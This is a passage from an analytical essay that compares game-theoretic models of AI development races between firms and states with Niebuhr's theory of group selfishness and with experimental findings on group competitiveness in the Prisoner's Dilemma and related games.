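When each team knows only its own capability, a large risk remains even as enmity approaches zero. For two teams with µ = 1, the formula gives a risk of 34 per cent at *e* = 0.01, and the risk approaches one-third as *e* shrinks further. With *n* teams and µ = 1, it approaches 1/(*n* + 1). The risk disappears in the other two cases. When nobody knows any capabilities, two teams with µ = 1 already choose full safety at *e* = 0.5, and when capabilities are public, the risk is about 1 per cent at *e* = 0.01.

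The algebra is correct, and the result arises because the scores bunch together. At *e* = 0.01, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/1.01, which uses up almost all its capability, so every score lies between 0 and 0.01. A team with a capability of 0.5 that cuts its safety by only 0.001 therefore raises its chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. Because the team hardly cares about winning, this adds only about 0.0005 to its expected payoff. But the extra danger subtracts about the same amount, so the team has no reason to be more careful.

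The weakest teams cause this bunching. If everyone else chose full safety, a team with almost no chance of winning would lose almost nothing by cutting safety a little. The teams just above it would then cut to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest. At *e* = 0, no team has any reason to overtake another, and full safety is an equilibrium. So the risk jumps from zero to about one-third as soon as the teams care at all about who wins.

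This result holds only if luck plays no part in deciding the winner. If luck matters even slightly, a tiny cut in safety can no longer move a team past a crowd of rivals, so the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues gives full safety as enmity approaches zero. Luck surely matters in a real race, so the remaining one-third is poor evidence that friendly developers would be dangerous in one.

### What the model leaves out

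Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, questions this in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. He argues that customers may reward careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Where this is true, a company that wants to win has a selfish reason to take precautions, but only those its customers notice.

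Assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster may understate the danger of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser also runs dangerous tests. If both teams' precautions count equally, each team bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the two-team race with no information and *e* = 1, equilibrium safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so the probability of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

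The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot start carefully and watch their rivals, or slow down when a rival does. Later models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let developers change speed as they go, and restraint can then be an equilibrium.

A more important limitation for a comparison with Niebuhr is that the model cannot represent a group that is more selfish than its members. It treats each team as a single mind with one level of enmity, so members cannot disagree. Suppose the staff of two AI companies would each act on an enmity of 0.4 if they decided alone, but their companies act on 0.8. With µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the disaster probability is zero at 0.4 and 37.5 per cent at 0.8. This calculation shows how much such a difference would affect the risk, but is not evidence that the difference exists.

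The teams' beliefs are also correct. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know how likely each capability is, how hostile their rivals are, and how much safety a rival in a given position will choose. Real rivals can be wrong about these things. Albert Einstein supported the American atomic programme because he feared a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

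A calculation that is not in either paper shows how much such mistakes can matter. Two teams with µ = 1, no information about capabilities and an enmity of 0.4 would both choose full safety if they understood each other. But if each wrongly expects its rival to choose a safety of only 0.5, as a team with an enmity of 1 would, its best reply is to choose 0.7. The risk of disaster is then 30 per cent, although neither team is hostile enough to want the race. An incentive model can be used to calculate the consequences of this mistake once someone assumes it, while Niebuhr's theory predicts that groups will err in this direction.

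### Enmity as a moral quantity

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and do not ask why it has that value, though it has a large effect on the result. Enmity also has a large effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states. In that model, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

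A team's enmity is how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own win, divided by how much worse it considers a disaster than its own win. A team that values winning at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 0.5. A team could have several motives for valuing the outcomes this way.

A team might hate its rival and resent the rival's success. Emery-Xu and colleagues count existing rivalry as one source of enmity, and suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in the 1940s if Britain had been the other country building an atomic bomb. They say enmity also comes from how much a country would lose by coming second, which can be a lot even without hatred.

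The team might also be greedy, and Bova and colleagues attribute much of the enmity between companies to the pursuit of profit. They studied an agreement under which the winner gives away part of an enormous profit. If the companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve their effective enmity, even though their feelings about each other would not change.

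Or the team might sincerely believe that its own AI would do more good. A developer that cares only about humanity, but thinks a rival's successful AI would bring the world half as much benefit as its own, has an enmity of 0.5, the same as a company that simply wants the money. If capabilities are public and either developer leads by 0.2, it will choose a safety of 0.4. Amodei's fear of AI in the hands of authoritarian states is a concern of this kind, because such an AI could work exactly as its makers intended and still be bad for everyone else.

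Another calculation that is not in the papers separates motives from circumstances. Suppose a company gets 1 for itself if it wins and *b* if its rival succeeds, perhaps through better medicine or a share of the market. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the rival's result, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example. Winning is then worth 1 + *wb* and losing is worth *b* + *w*, so *e* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)/(1 + *wb*). If *b* is 0.2 and *w* is 0, enmity is 0.8, which gives the 37.5 per cent risk in the two-company example. The risk disappears if *b* rises to 0.6, which reduces enmity to 0.4. It also disappears if *b* stays at 0.2 and *w* rises to 0.5, which reduces enmity to 0.36. Someone who knows only that enmity has fallen therefore cannot tell whether the companies have better incentives or better motives.

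The ratio also makes it hard to use the model to explain why people who fear extinction race, because the worse they think a disaster would be, the lower their enmity. If the team that valued winning at 100 and a rival's success at 50 came to value a disaster at −900, its enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. With two such teams and µ = 1, the risk would be zero with no information and 5 per cent with public information. It would remain high, at 37 per cent, only with private information, and that result depends on the absence of luck. To explain a reckless race between such people with this model, one has to suppose that they think a rival's success would be almost as bad as extinction, or that they think a disaster would be less bad than their warnings imply.

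In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) offers another explanation, in which greater fear makes a developer hurry. Two players decide when to release a powerful AI. Releasing it first costs *I* and brings a prize *V* if the AI is safe, while an unsafe AI causes each player a loss of *D*, whoever released it. If both players think they are equally likely to release a safe AI, the expected loss from disaster is the same whoever goes first, so it does not affect the choice between going first and letting the rival go first, however large *D* is.

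But suppose a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. This gives it an additional reason to go first, equal to *D* × (0.9 − 0.8), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If *D* is 1,000, the premium is 100. Even a player that didn't want the prize would go first if its losses from doing so were less than 100, and doubling *D* would double that limit. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman. Their statements show that they offer it as a justification, but are weaker evidence that it motivates them.

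Tan's result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because a player in Tan's model who doesn't go first can only let a less careful rival release its AI, so waiting cannot make the world safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes more precautions reduces the danger if it wins, and it doesn't misjudge how careful its rival will be. The saviour premium is a belief about the rival's carelessness, while enmity is about how bad the rival's success would be. A developer may have both, and either can make it race without any greed or hatred. Both models leave open whether the developer has good evidence for its low opinion of its rival.

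Armstrong and colleagues mention, but set aside, enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Their no-information formula can still be calculated, and for two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 2 it would give a risk of 75 per cent. The public formula no longer works, because it would give the second team a safety level below zero. A group as proud as those Niebuhr described might sincerely believe that a world under its rival would not be worth saving, though an enmity above 1 may seem absurd in a company that wants to make money.

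## When holding back is also rational

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot stay out of the race or respond to a rival's restraint. Several newer models let developers do one or both, and purely self-interested developers may then all hold back without a law requiring it.

People who consider this hopeless often say the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break out and win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage and argues that it misidentifies the game.

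### The risk at which racing stops paying

In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds loses control of its AI with probability *p*, and in that disaster both sides lose *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and the loss cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of disaster.

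If the rival pauses, building is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* on average, and pausing is worth 0. Building is the better choice only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 per cent.

Pausing while the rival builds is always a mistake in this model. The side that pauses faces the same risk of disaster, and it is certain to lose if there is no disaster. The table gives A's average payoffs when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, at one risk below the threshold and one above it.

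| A's average payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| A pauses, B builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, A does better by building whatever B does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20 per cent, A does better by pausing if B pauses and by building if B builds, so the game is a Stag Hunt.

The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that a pause could work only if the probability of disaster were "well north of 50%". His claim is true only if winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If they also think disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer a joint pause to winning against a rival who has paused.

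They may not weigh the two that way. One reader of the post objected that a leader who builds superintelligence quickly might live almost forever, which would make *W*, the value of winning, enormous for him personally. A leader who valued winning three times as much as he feared disaster would build against a pausing rival at any risk of disaster below 75 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the usual estimates make racing look too attractive, because racing makes disaster more likely than its supporters admit and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.) They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. This is a much stronger claim than the post's, and it depends on their estimates of both the risk and the prize.

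Restraint can also fail because both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. This happens at a low enough risk if losing costs a side less than winning would gain it. With the numbers in the table, but with no cost to the loser, both prefer to race whenever *p* is below about 5.3 per cent. Neither side then needs to trust or restrain the other, though people outside the race might still object to it.

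### How much trust a pause requires

Above the threshold, pausing is the better choice only for a side that is confident enough that its rival will pause too. The post doesn't calculate how confident, but this can be worked out from its payoffs. If *q* is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is better when *q* is above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). The required confidence falls as the risk rises. With *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, a side needs to be 81 per cent sure that its rival will pause when the risk is 12 per cent, 44 per cent sure when it is 20 per cent, and 11 per cent sure when it is 50 per cent.

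The post also points out that fear of losing never turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The threshold between the two games doesn't depend on the cost of losing, because a side whose rival has really paused is in no danger of losing. But this fear still makes a pause harder to reach. If the cost of losing in the 20 per cent example rises from 10 to 90, so that a rival's victory is as bad as disaster, the trust required rises from 44 to 80 per cent. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this change raises enmity from 0.2 to 1. Two hostile countries could therefore be in a Stag Hunt and still have little chance of pausing.

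In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two games when the alternative to racing is a normal pace of development. Two countries each choose this baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, where *x* is below one-half.

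Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, the harm the country expects from the danger, and a coordination game like the Stag Hunt if it is less. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating gains 0.3 × 60, or 18. Both countries can keep to the baseline in equilibrium if each thinks the harm from the danger is greater than 18.

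Once one country accelerates, the other is no safer if it holds back, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If it added more than 18 in this example, each country would keep to the baseline even if its rival accelerated, and trust would no longer matter.

Their second model lets the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with smaller rewards from ordinary AI along the way. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Suppose *c* is only 10, which makes the single choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose also that each round without AGI brings each country 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. By the report's formula, caution is stable if the chance of AGI arriving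 in each round is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent, because there will probably be no later round in which to carry out the threat. If this is right, cooperation between developers should become harder to sustain as they come to believe that AGI is close.

### When a pause doesn't mean giving up

In the post's model, a side that pauses while the other builds loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the pausing side may still win, because racing makes a side faster but doesn't guarantee that it finishes first. This is the KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model that The New Indian Express described. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

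Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be more than 1. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, the states are in a Stag Hunt.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the state behind it races.
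- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Their formulas show how these worlds depend on *C*. With the states level, nothing for the loser and a small role for luck (the paper's σ is 0.1), both states race when *C* is below about 1.6 and are in the Trust world when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does, because it might still win, and its safe victory would prevent a catastrophe that it fears nine times as much as it values winning.

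Suppose instead that one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Both still race when *C* is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races to catch up. Above 3.6, both pause even if neither trusts the other. In this example, restraint is easier when one state has a clear lead than when the two are evenly matched.

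More luck also makes restraint easier. When σ is 0.2 and the states are level, each pauses unconditionally once *C* is above about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes a lead or a burst of speed matter less. The result therefore supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that states race less when luck matters more, but it is little evidence of how they behave when superintelligence might be impossible.

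The paper also argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Its evidence includes open letters from 2023, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show that many people are worried, but *C* in the model is the cost as seen by whoever decides whether to race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, concedes that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. It also insists that its argument is "not a moral appeal", since a selfish state could want a pause.

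### Firms that watch each other

A choice between building and pausing is too simple to describe companies that release a new model every few months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove this risk until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous AI already exists.

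The firms care only about profit. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both become richer if both advance. Two levels of risk divide the model into three regions. These levels are easiest to calculate when the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. In an invented example, α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent and *g* is one-half.

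| Yearly risk above the threshold | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% | Both firms race; they cannot keep pacing together |
| Between the two levels | 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% | Pacing; permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

Pacing here means that firms at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. If both race instead, each firm's profit grows faster by half of 10 per cent, or 5 percentage points a year. When the yearly risk is below 5 per cent, the firms value this extra growth more than safety, and either would abandon a joint slowdown. When the risk is higher, both prefer to pace together. But a leader that slows down while its rival races gives up half of its own 20 per cent, or 10 points of growth, and its rival's progress still hurts its profits. So at a risk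 between 5 and 10 per cent, racing is still the best reply to a firm that will always race.

Even in the region with the lowest risk, the chance of disaster is 55 per cent if the yearly risk is 4 per cent and the firms race for twenty years. The firms accept this risk because they discount distant profits and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the harm to society.

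Under the strategy that supports pacing, the firm behind races until it catches up. The leader may advance a little further, but then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has reached them, they advance together as it moves. The leader gives up its lead because it would rather share a safe market than dominate one that may be about to end.

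Whether this makes sense depends on what the leader expects to happen next. In one of the paper's examples, from the region where both outcomes are possible, a leader slows down at the threshold until its rival catches up. If both firms then race, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. If both then pace, slowing down was the right choice. The leader's technology and profits are the same in both cases, and only its rival's later conduct differs.

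If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because it would lose a lot of growth during a long pause while the danger continued. Faster progress in safety makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, and greater patience can do the same.

Niebuhr thought that power does not end insecurity, which is a reason to doubt that a leader would wait. The paper doesn't discuss Niebuhr. But if a leading company let a rival catch up for the sake of safety, when it could easily have kept its lead, its behavior would be consistent with the paper's model and unlikely under Niebuhr's theory.

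In an extension of the model, each firm's new AI stays secret, and produces neither profit nor danger, until a fixed delay has passed. A firm can therefore build up a lead before its rival can see it and respond. In the invented example, if firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 7 per cent, the paper's formula implies that pacing remains possible with a delay of nearly five years. At a yearly risk of 5.5 per cent, just above the lower level, it remains possible with a delay of only about one year. Below the lower level, pacing fails even with a short delay, and above the upper level it is possible with a delay of any length.

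### How much of the pressure comes from competition

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk that AGI will be disastrous when it arrives. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are few of them, but above a critical number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They resemble the developers who warn of catastrophe and continue to build, and the model does not require them to be dishonest or confused.

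*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, estimates the effects of racing with a model of three laboratories. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories devote 50 per cent of their computing power to capability and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

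Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk at each moment. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later. Racing laboratories require about 8.3 per cent, which has three parts:

- Discounting of later profits accounts for the same 0.25 per cent.
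- Shared hazard adds 0.50 per cent, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three.
- The contest adds 7.5 per cent, because arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan did not measure the strength of the contest, which seems to explain nearly everything. He assumed that racing laboratories would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest strength that would make this an equilibrium. The 7.5 per cent is therefore whatever remains of the assumed speed after accounting for discounting and shared hazard. If laboratories also hurry because they are proud or afraid of falling behind, Gan would be attributing that haste to the commercial prize. A follower of Niebuhr could accept all of Gan's arithmetic and still attribute some of the largest number to pride or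 fear.

The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39 per cent of it. The two causes reinforce each other, since a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more easily tempted by the prize. When he assumes that full-speed development has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

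One careful laboratory reduces the danger by much less than a common rule would. If it alone adopts the speed of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 81 per cent with four, even when the total danger at any given speed is the same.

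Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, but in his model each laboratory chooses one level of research and keeps to it. It cannot slow down on condition that others do, or speed up again if one of them cheats. His result therefore applies to unconditional restraint and isn't evidence against agreements in which firms watch each other and respond.

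### What payoffs cannot decide

If racing and restraint are both equilibria, the payoffs alone cannot explain which one happens. Two pairs of companies could have the same technology, the same profits and the same fear of disaster, and one pair could race while the other held back. To predict what each pair would do, we would also need to know what each company expected of its rival. The incentive explanation is therefore incomplete in these cases, though not wrong.

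Niebuhr's theory could supply part of what is missing. If groups are worse than their members at understanding what a rival intends, they will tend to underestimate *q*. In the post's model with a 20 per cent risk, a company pauses if it thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to pause, but builds if it thinks the figure is 40 per cent. A small bias could therefore start a race between two companies that would both rather stop. A biased estimate of *p* could matter as much. This argument is an inference from combining the two literatures, and none of the game theorists makes it.

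A company may also race because it has reasonable doubts about its rival, and those doubts need not come from pride. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing AI but cannot start again. Trust in this model means believing that the rival is rational, so a firm can trust a rival it thinks is completely selfish. When trust is low, in every equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and the probability of an endless race shrinks roughly with the square of the odds that a firm is irrational.

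In the same paper's model, firms may continue for a long time even when they see each other's progress perfectly and each knows that the other is rational. The latest point at which they would stop is the one chosen by a single firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to give up. An outside observer could therefore easily mistake their conduct for self-deception.

Where restraint is an equilibrium, a company that races only out of sensible distrust should slow down once it has good evidence that its rival has slowed. If it keeps finding new reasons for distrust, Niebuhr's account fits its behavior better.

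A theory based on vice is most likely to mislead where racing is the only equilibrium. In that case, two honest firms with accurate beliefs and no hostility will race if they maximise the profits in the model. If a critic blamed their pride and persuaded them to replace their chief executives, the new ones would race too. Niebuhr's explanation starts from a fault in the group, but firms without that fault could behave the same way here.

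A follower of Niebuhr can reply that collective egoism is already built into a company's payoffs and so helps to trap it. Suppose the disaster probability is 5 per cent and winning is worth 10. If the company counts a disaster as a loss of 90, its threshold is 10 per cent, so it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its employees, thinking as private citizens about everyone who would be harmed, might count the same disaster as a loss of 290. Their threshold would be 3.3 per cent, and two groups of such people would be in a Stag Hunt.

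This reply explains where a dilemma might come from, but it needs evidence that companies give outsiders less weight than their members would as individuals. Even if they do, the cause might not be the one Niebuhr had in mind. A company might discount harm to outsiders because it answers to shareholders, who don't bear most of that harm.

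## Rivalry between groups and the fear of falling behind

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have compared how groups and individuals play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some participants play one against one, while others discuss the game in a small group and make a joint choice against another group. In nearly all of their studies, Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues found that groups defected more often than individuals, a difference they called the discontinuity effect.

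*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons from the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, and concluded that groups are generally more competitive than individuals. Insko and Schopler co-wrote that review, but other researchers have found the effect too. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes several replications, including one in Japan.

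These results support Niebuhr's first prediction, that groups act more selfishly than their members. They also suggest that it takes much less to produce this effect than he supposed. Groups formed for an experiment have no flag, history or ruling class that profits from the conflict, and their members have given up nothing for them. If patriotism makes nations selfish, it seems to add to a tendency that already exists when a few people have to agree on a move.

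Wildschut and colleagues found that the effect is larger when the conflict of interest is severe and when members make one decision together instead of deciding separately. It is smaller when the experimenters make the opponent reciprocate, and larger when they make the opponent cooperate or leave it free to choose. One plausible reading is that groups take more advantage of a harmless opponent than individuals do, but behave more like individuals when selfishness brings retaliation. Niebuhr would have expected this, since he thought groups yielded to power more than to appeals, but so would anyone who believes that groups respond to incentives.

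The gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals is also larger when the two sides can talk freely. Communication makes individuals much less competitive, but it has less effect on groups because they distrust each other's messages. If this is also true of companies, a company's public promise to slow down will reassure a rival less than one researcher's private promise would reassure another.

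### Fear, greed and anonymity

Insko and Schopler's team proposed greed and fear as the two main reasons for the effect. Members of a group encourage greed in each other by treating a selfish choice as good for "us". People also expect a group to be greedier than a single person, so they fear it and protect themselves against it. In the game-theoretic models, greed would raise a group's enmity, which is how much it cares about beating its rival, and fear would lower *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint.

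The Prisoner's Dilemma cannot separate greed from fear, because both are reasons to defect. Garza, Becker and Kugler therefore added two other games in a 2011 working paper that Kugler and colleagues summarise. In a Stag Hunt, a greedy player who trusts the other side will cooperate, so only fear is a reason to defect. In Chicken, each side does best by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both, so greed is a reason to defect and fear is a reason to cooperate. Groups were more competitive than individuals by a similar amount in both games. The gap was significantly larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where greed and fear both favour defection.

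The Stag Hunt result matters most for pacing because, under several models, cautious AI developers could be in that game. If groups trust each other less than individuals do, two groups could end up in a race that two individuals with the same payoffs would have avoided.

Greed is easiest to isolate in the dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the other has to accept the result. The first side has nothing to fear from the other, so the amount it gives away should show how much it cares about the other. Cason and Mui found that groups tended to give more than individuals, but Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups gave significantly less. Cason and Mui's groups had two members, who talked face to face and later had to come to the front of the room for their payment, while Luhan and colleagues' groups had three members, who communicated by computer. Luhan and colleagues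 suggest that their participants were more selfish partly because they were more anonymous.

Other researchers had already proposed anonymity as a third explanation of the discontinuity effect. Members of a group can hide behind its decision and avoid the blame they would face for defecting alone. Wildschut, Lodewijkx and Insko found that groups were more competitive when a procedure such as majority voting made it impossible to trace the choice to any one member.

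This explanation does not require a group to care less about outsiders or to reason badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, A gains 1 by rushing, whatever B does. Suppose A is a person who would suffer embarrassment worth 1.5 if people knew she had chosen to rush. She takes care, because the embarrassment outweighs the gain. If a secret vote reduces the embarrassment to 0.5, she votes to rush, though her motives and her understanding of the game haven't changed. An AI company's chief executive gets little of this protection, because the public associates the company's decisions with that person. The hundreds of people who each contribute a little to a rushed release get much more.

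The way groups combine their members' wishes may also make them more selfish. Morgan and Tindale found that when only one member wanted to defect, the whole group defected more than half the time. Suppose, for example, that each person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to defect. In a group of three, the chance that exactly one does is 44 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 22 per cent. If a lone defector prevails half the time and a majority always prevails, the group will defect 44 per cent of the time, even though its members are no greedier or more frightened than they would be alone.

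Comparing a group with its members is harder if the group changes them. Robert and Carnevale studied the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other side refuses. Groups offered less than individuals did, and the best predictor of a group's offer was its most competitive member's own offer. When the members later played alone, their offers stayed low. Someone who tested them only then would conclude that the group was no more selfish than its members, and would miss that it had made them less generous.

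### Are groups less rational than their members?

Niebuhr's second prediction was that groups behave worse because they reason less well. Economists have found nearly the opposite. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), Charness and Sutter concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most of the games they reviewed.

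Standard game theory assumes that players reason without mistakes and care only about their own payoffs. A group may come closer to its predictions than an individual because it thinks more clearly, because it is more selfish, or both. Someone who cooperates in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma may be generous, or may not have noticed that defecting pays more whatever the other side does. If discussion corrects that mistake, the group will defect more often without being any less generous.

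Some experiments test reasoning more directly. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, usually two-thirds, of the average. Groups start no better than individuals but learn faster, and they win more when playing against individuals because they correctly guess what the individuals will choose. In another experiment, Cooper and Kagel found that groups were better at putting themselves in an opponent's position and adjusting their strategy. This is close to the ability Niebuhr thought groups lacked, but he was also thinking of sympathy with what other people need. A group can understand a rival well and use that knowledge only to beat it.

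Groups may be better at self-criticism too. Sniezek and Henry found that discussion reduced overconfidence by 24 per cent. Niebuhr's view that groups mistake criticism for disunity resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that members of close-knit groups stop questioning ideas to avoid conflict. Kugler and colleagues report that the theory is popular but has little support, and that experiments have rarely found the bad decisions it predicts.

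There are exceptions, some of which resemble an AI race. When Whyte gave participants a failing project that had already absorbed a lot of money, groups were more likely than individuals to keep investing in it. In some auctions, groups are also more likely to suffer from the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins and pays too much. AI companies have likewise spent enormous sums and are competing for a prize of uncertain value. But Sheremeta and Zhang found that groups overspent less than individuals in Tullock contests, in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with its rivals. Tullock contests are arguably a better model of an AI race than auctions, since the company that spends the most on research can still lose.

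Prediction 2 therefore fails as a general claim about reasoning, but prediction 1 still stands. Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans found evidence for both conclusions when they compared how groups and individuals harvest a resource. A group that had the resource to itself was less short-sighted than an individual, but groups competed harder than individuals when several users shared the resource.

Groups might reason well in general and still be too suspicious of rivals, so this part of prediction 2 is harder to dismiss. In the trust game, a sender gives some money to a recipient, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Kugler and three colleagues found in 2007 that groups sent less than individuals and expected to get less back, although groups in the recipient's role were just as trustworthy as individuals. The group senders seem to have misjudged their partners.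 In experiments by Cox and by Song, however, groups returned less than individuals did, so a sender facing a group would have had good reason to be wary. Too few studies have measured what groups believe about their opponents to show that their distrust is usually mistaken.

### What happens when the game is repeated

A selfish player who reasons well will defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but may cooperate if the game continues, so repeated games can help show whether players defect out of intelligence or hostility. If groups defect because they are good at pursuing their own interests, they should learn to cooperate once cooperation serves those interests.

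*Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 teams of two with 104 individuals. Each side earned 105 points in a round if both cooperated and 75 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 175 and the other earned 5. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same opponent, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. After each match, the players moved on to a new opponent.

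In the first round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 10.3 per cent of games between teams and 19.2 per cent of games between individuals, which is the usual discontinuity effect. By the last match that both kinds of player reached, teams were cooperating more than individuals, at 55.2 per cent compared with 36.5 per cent.

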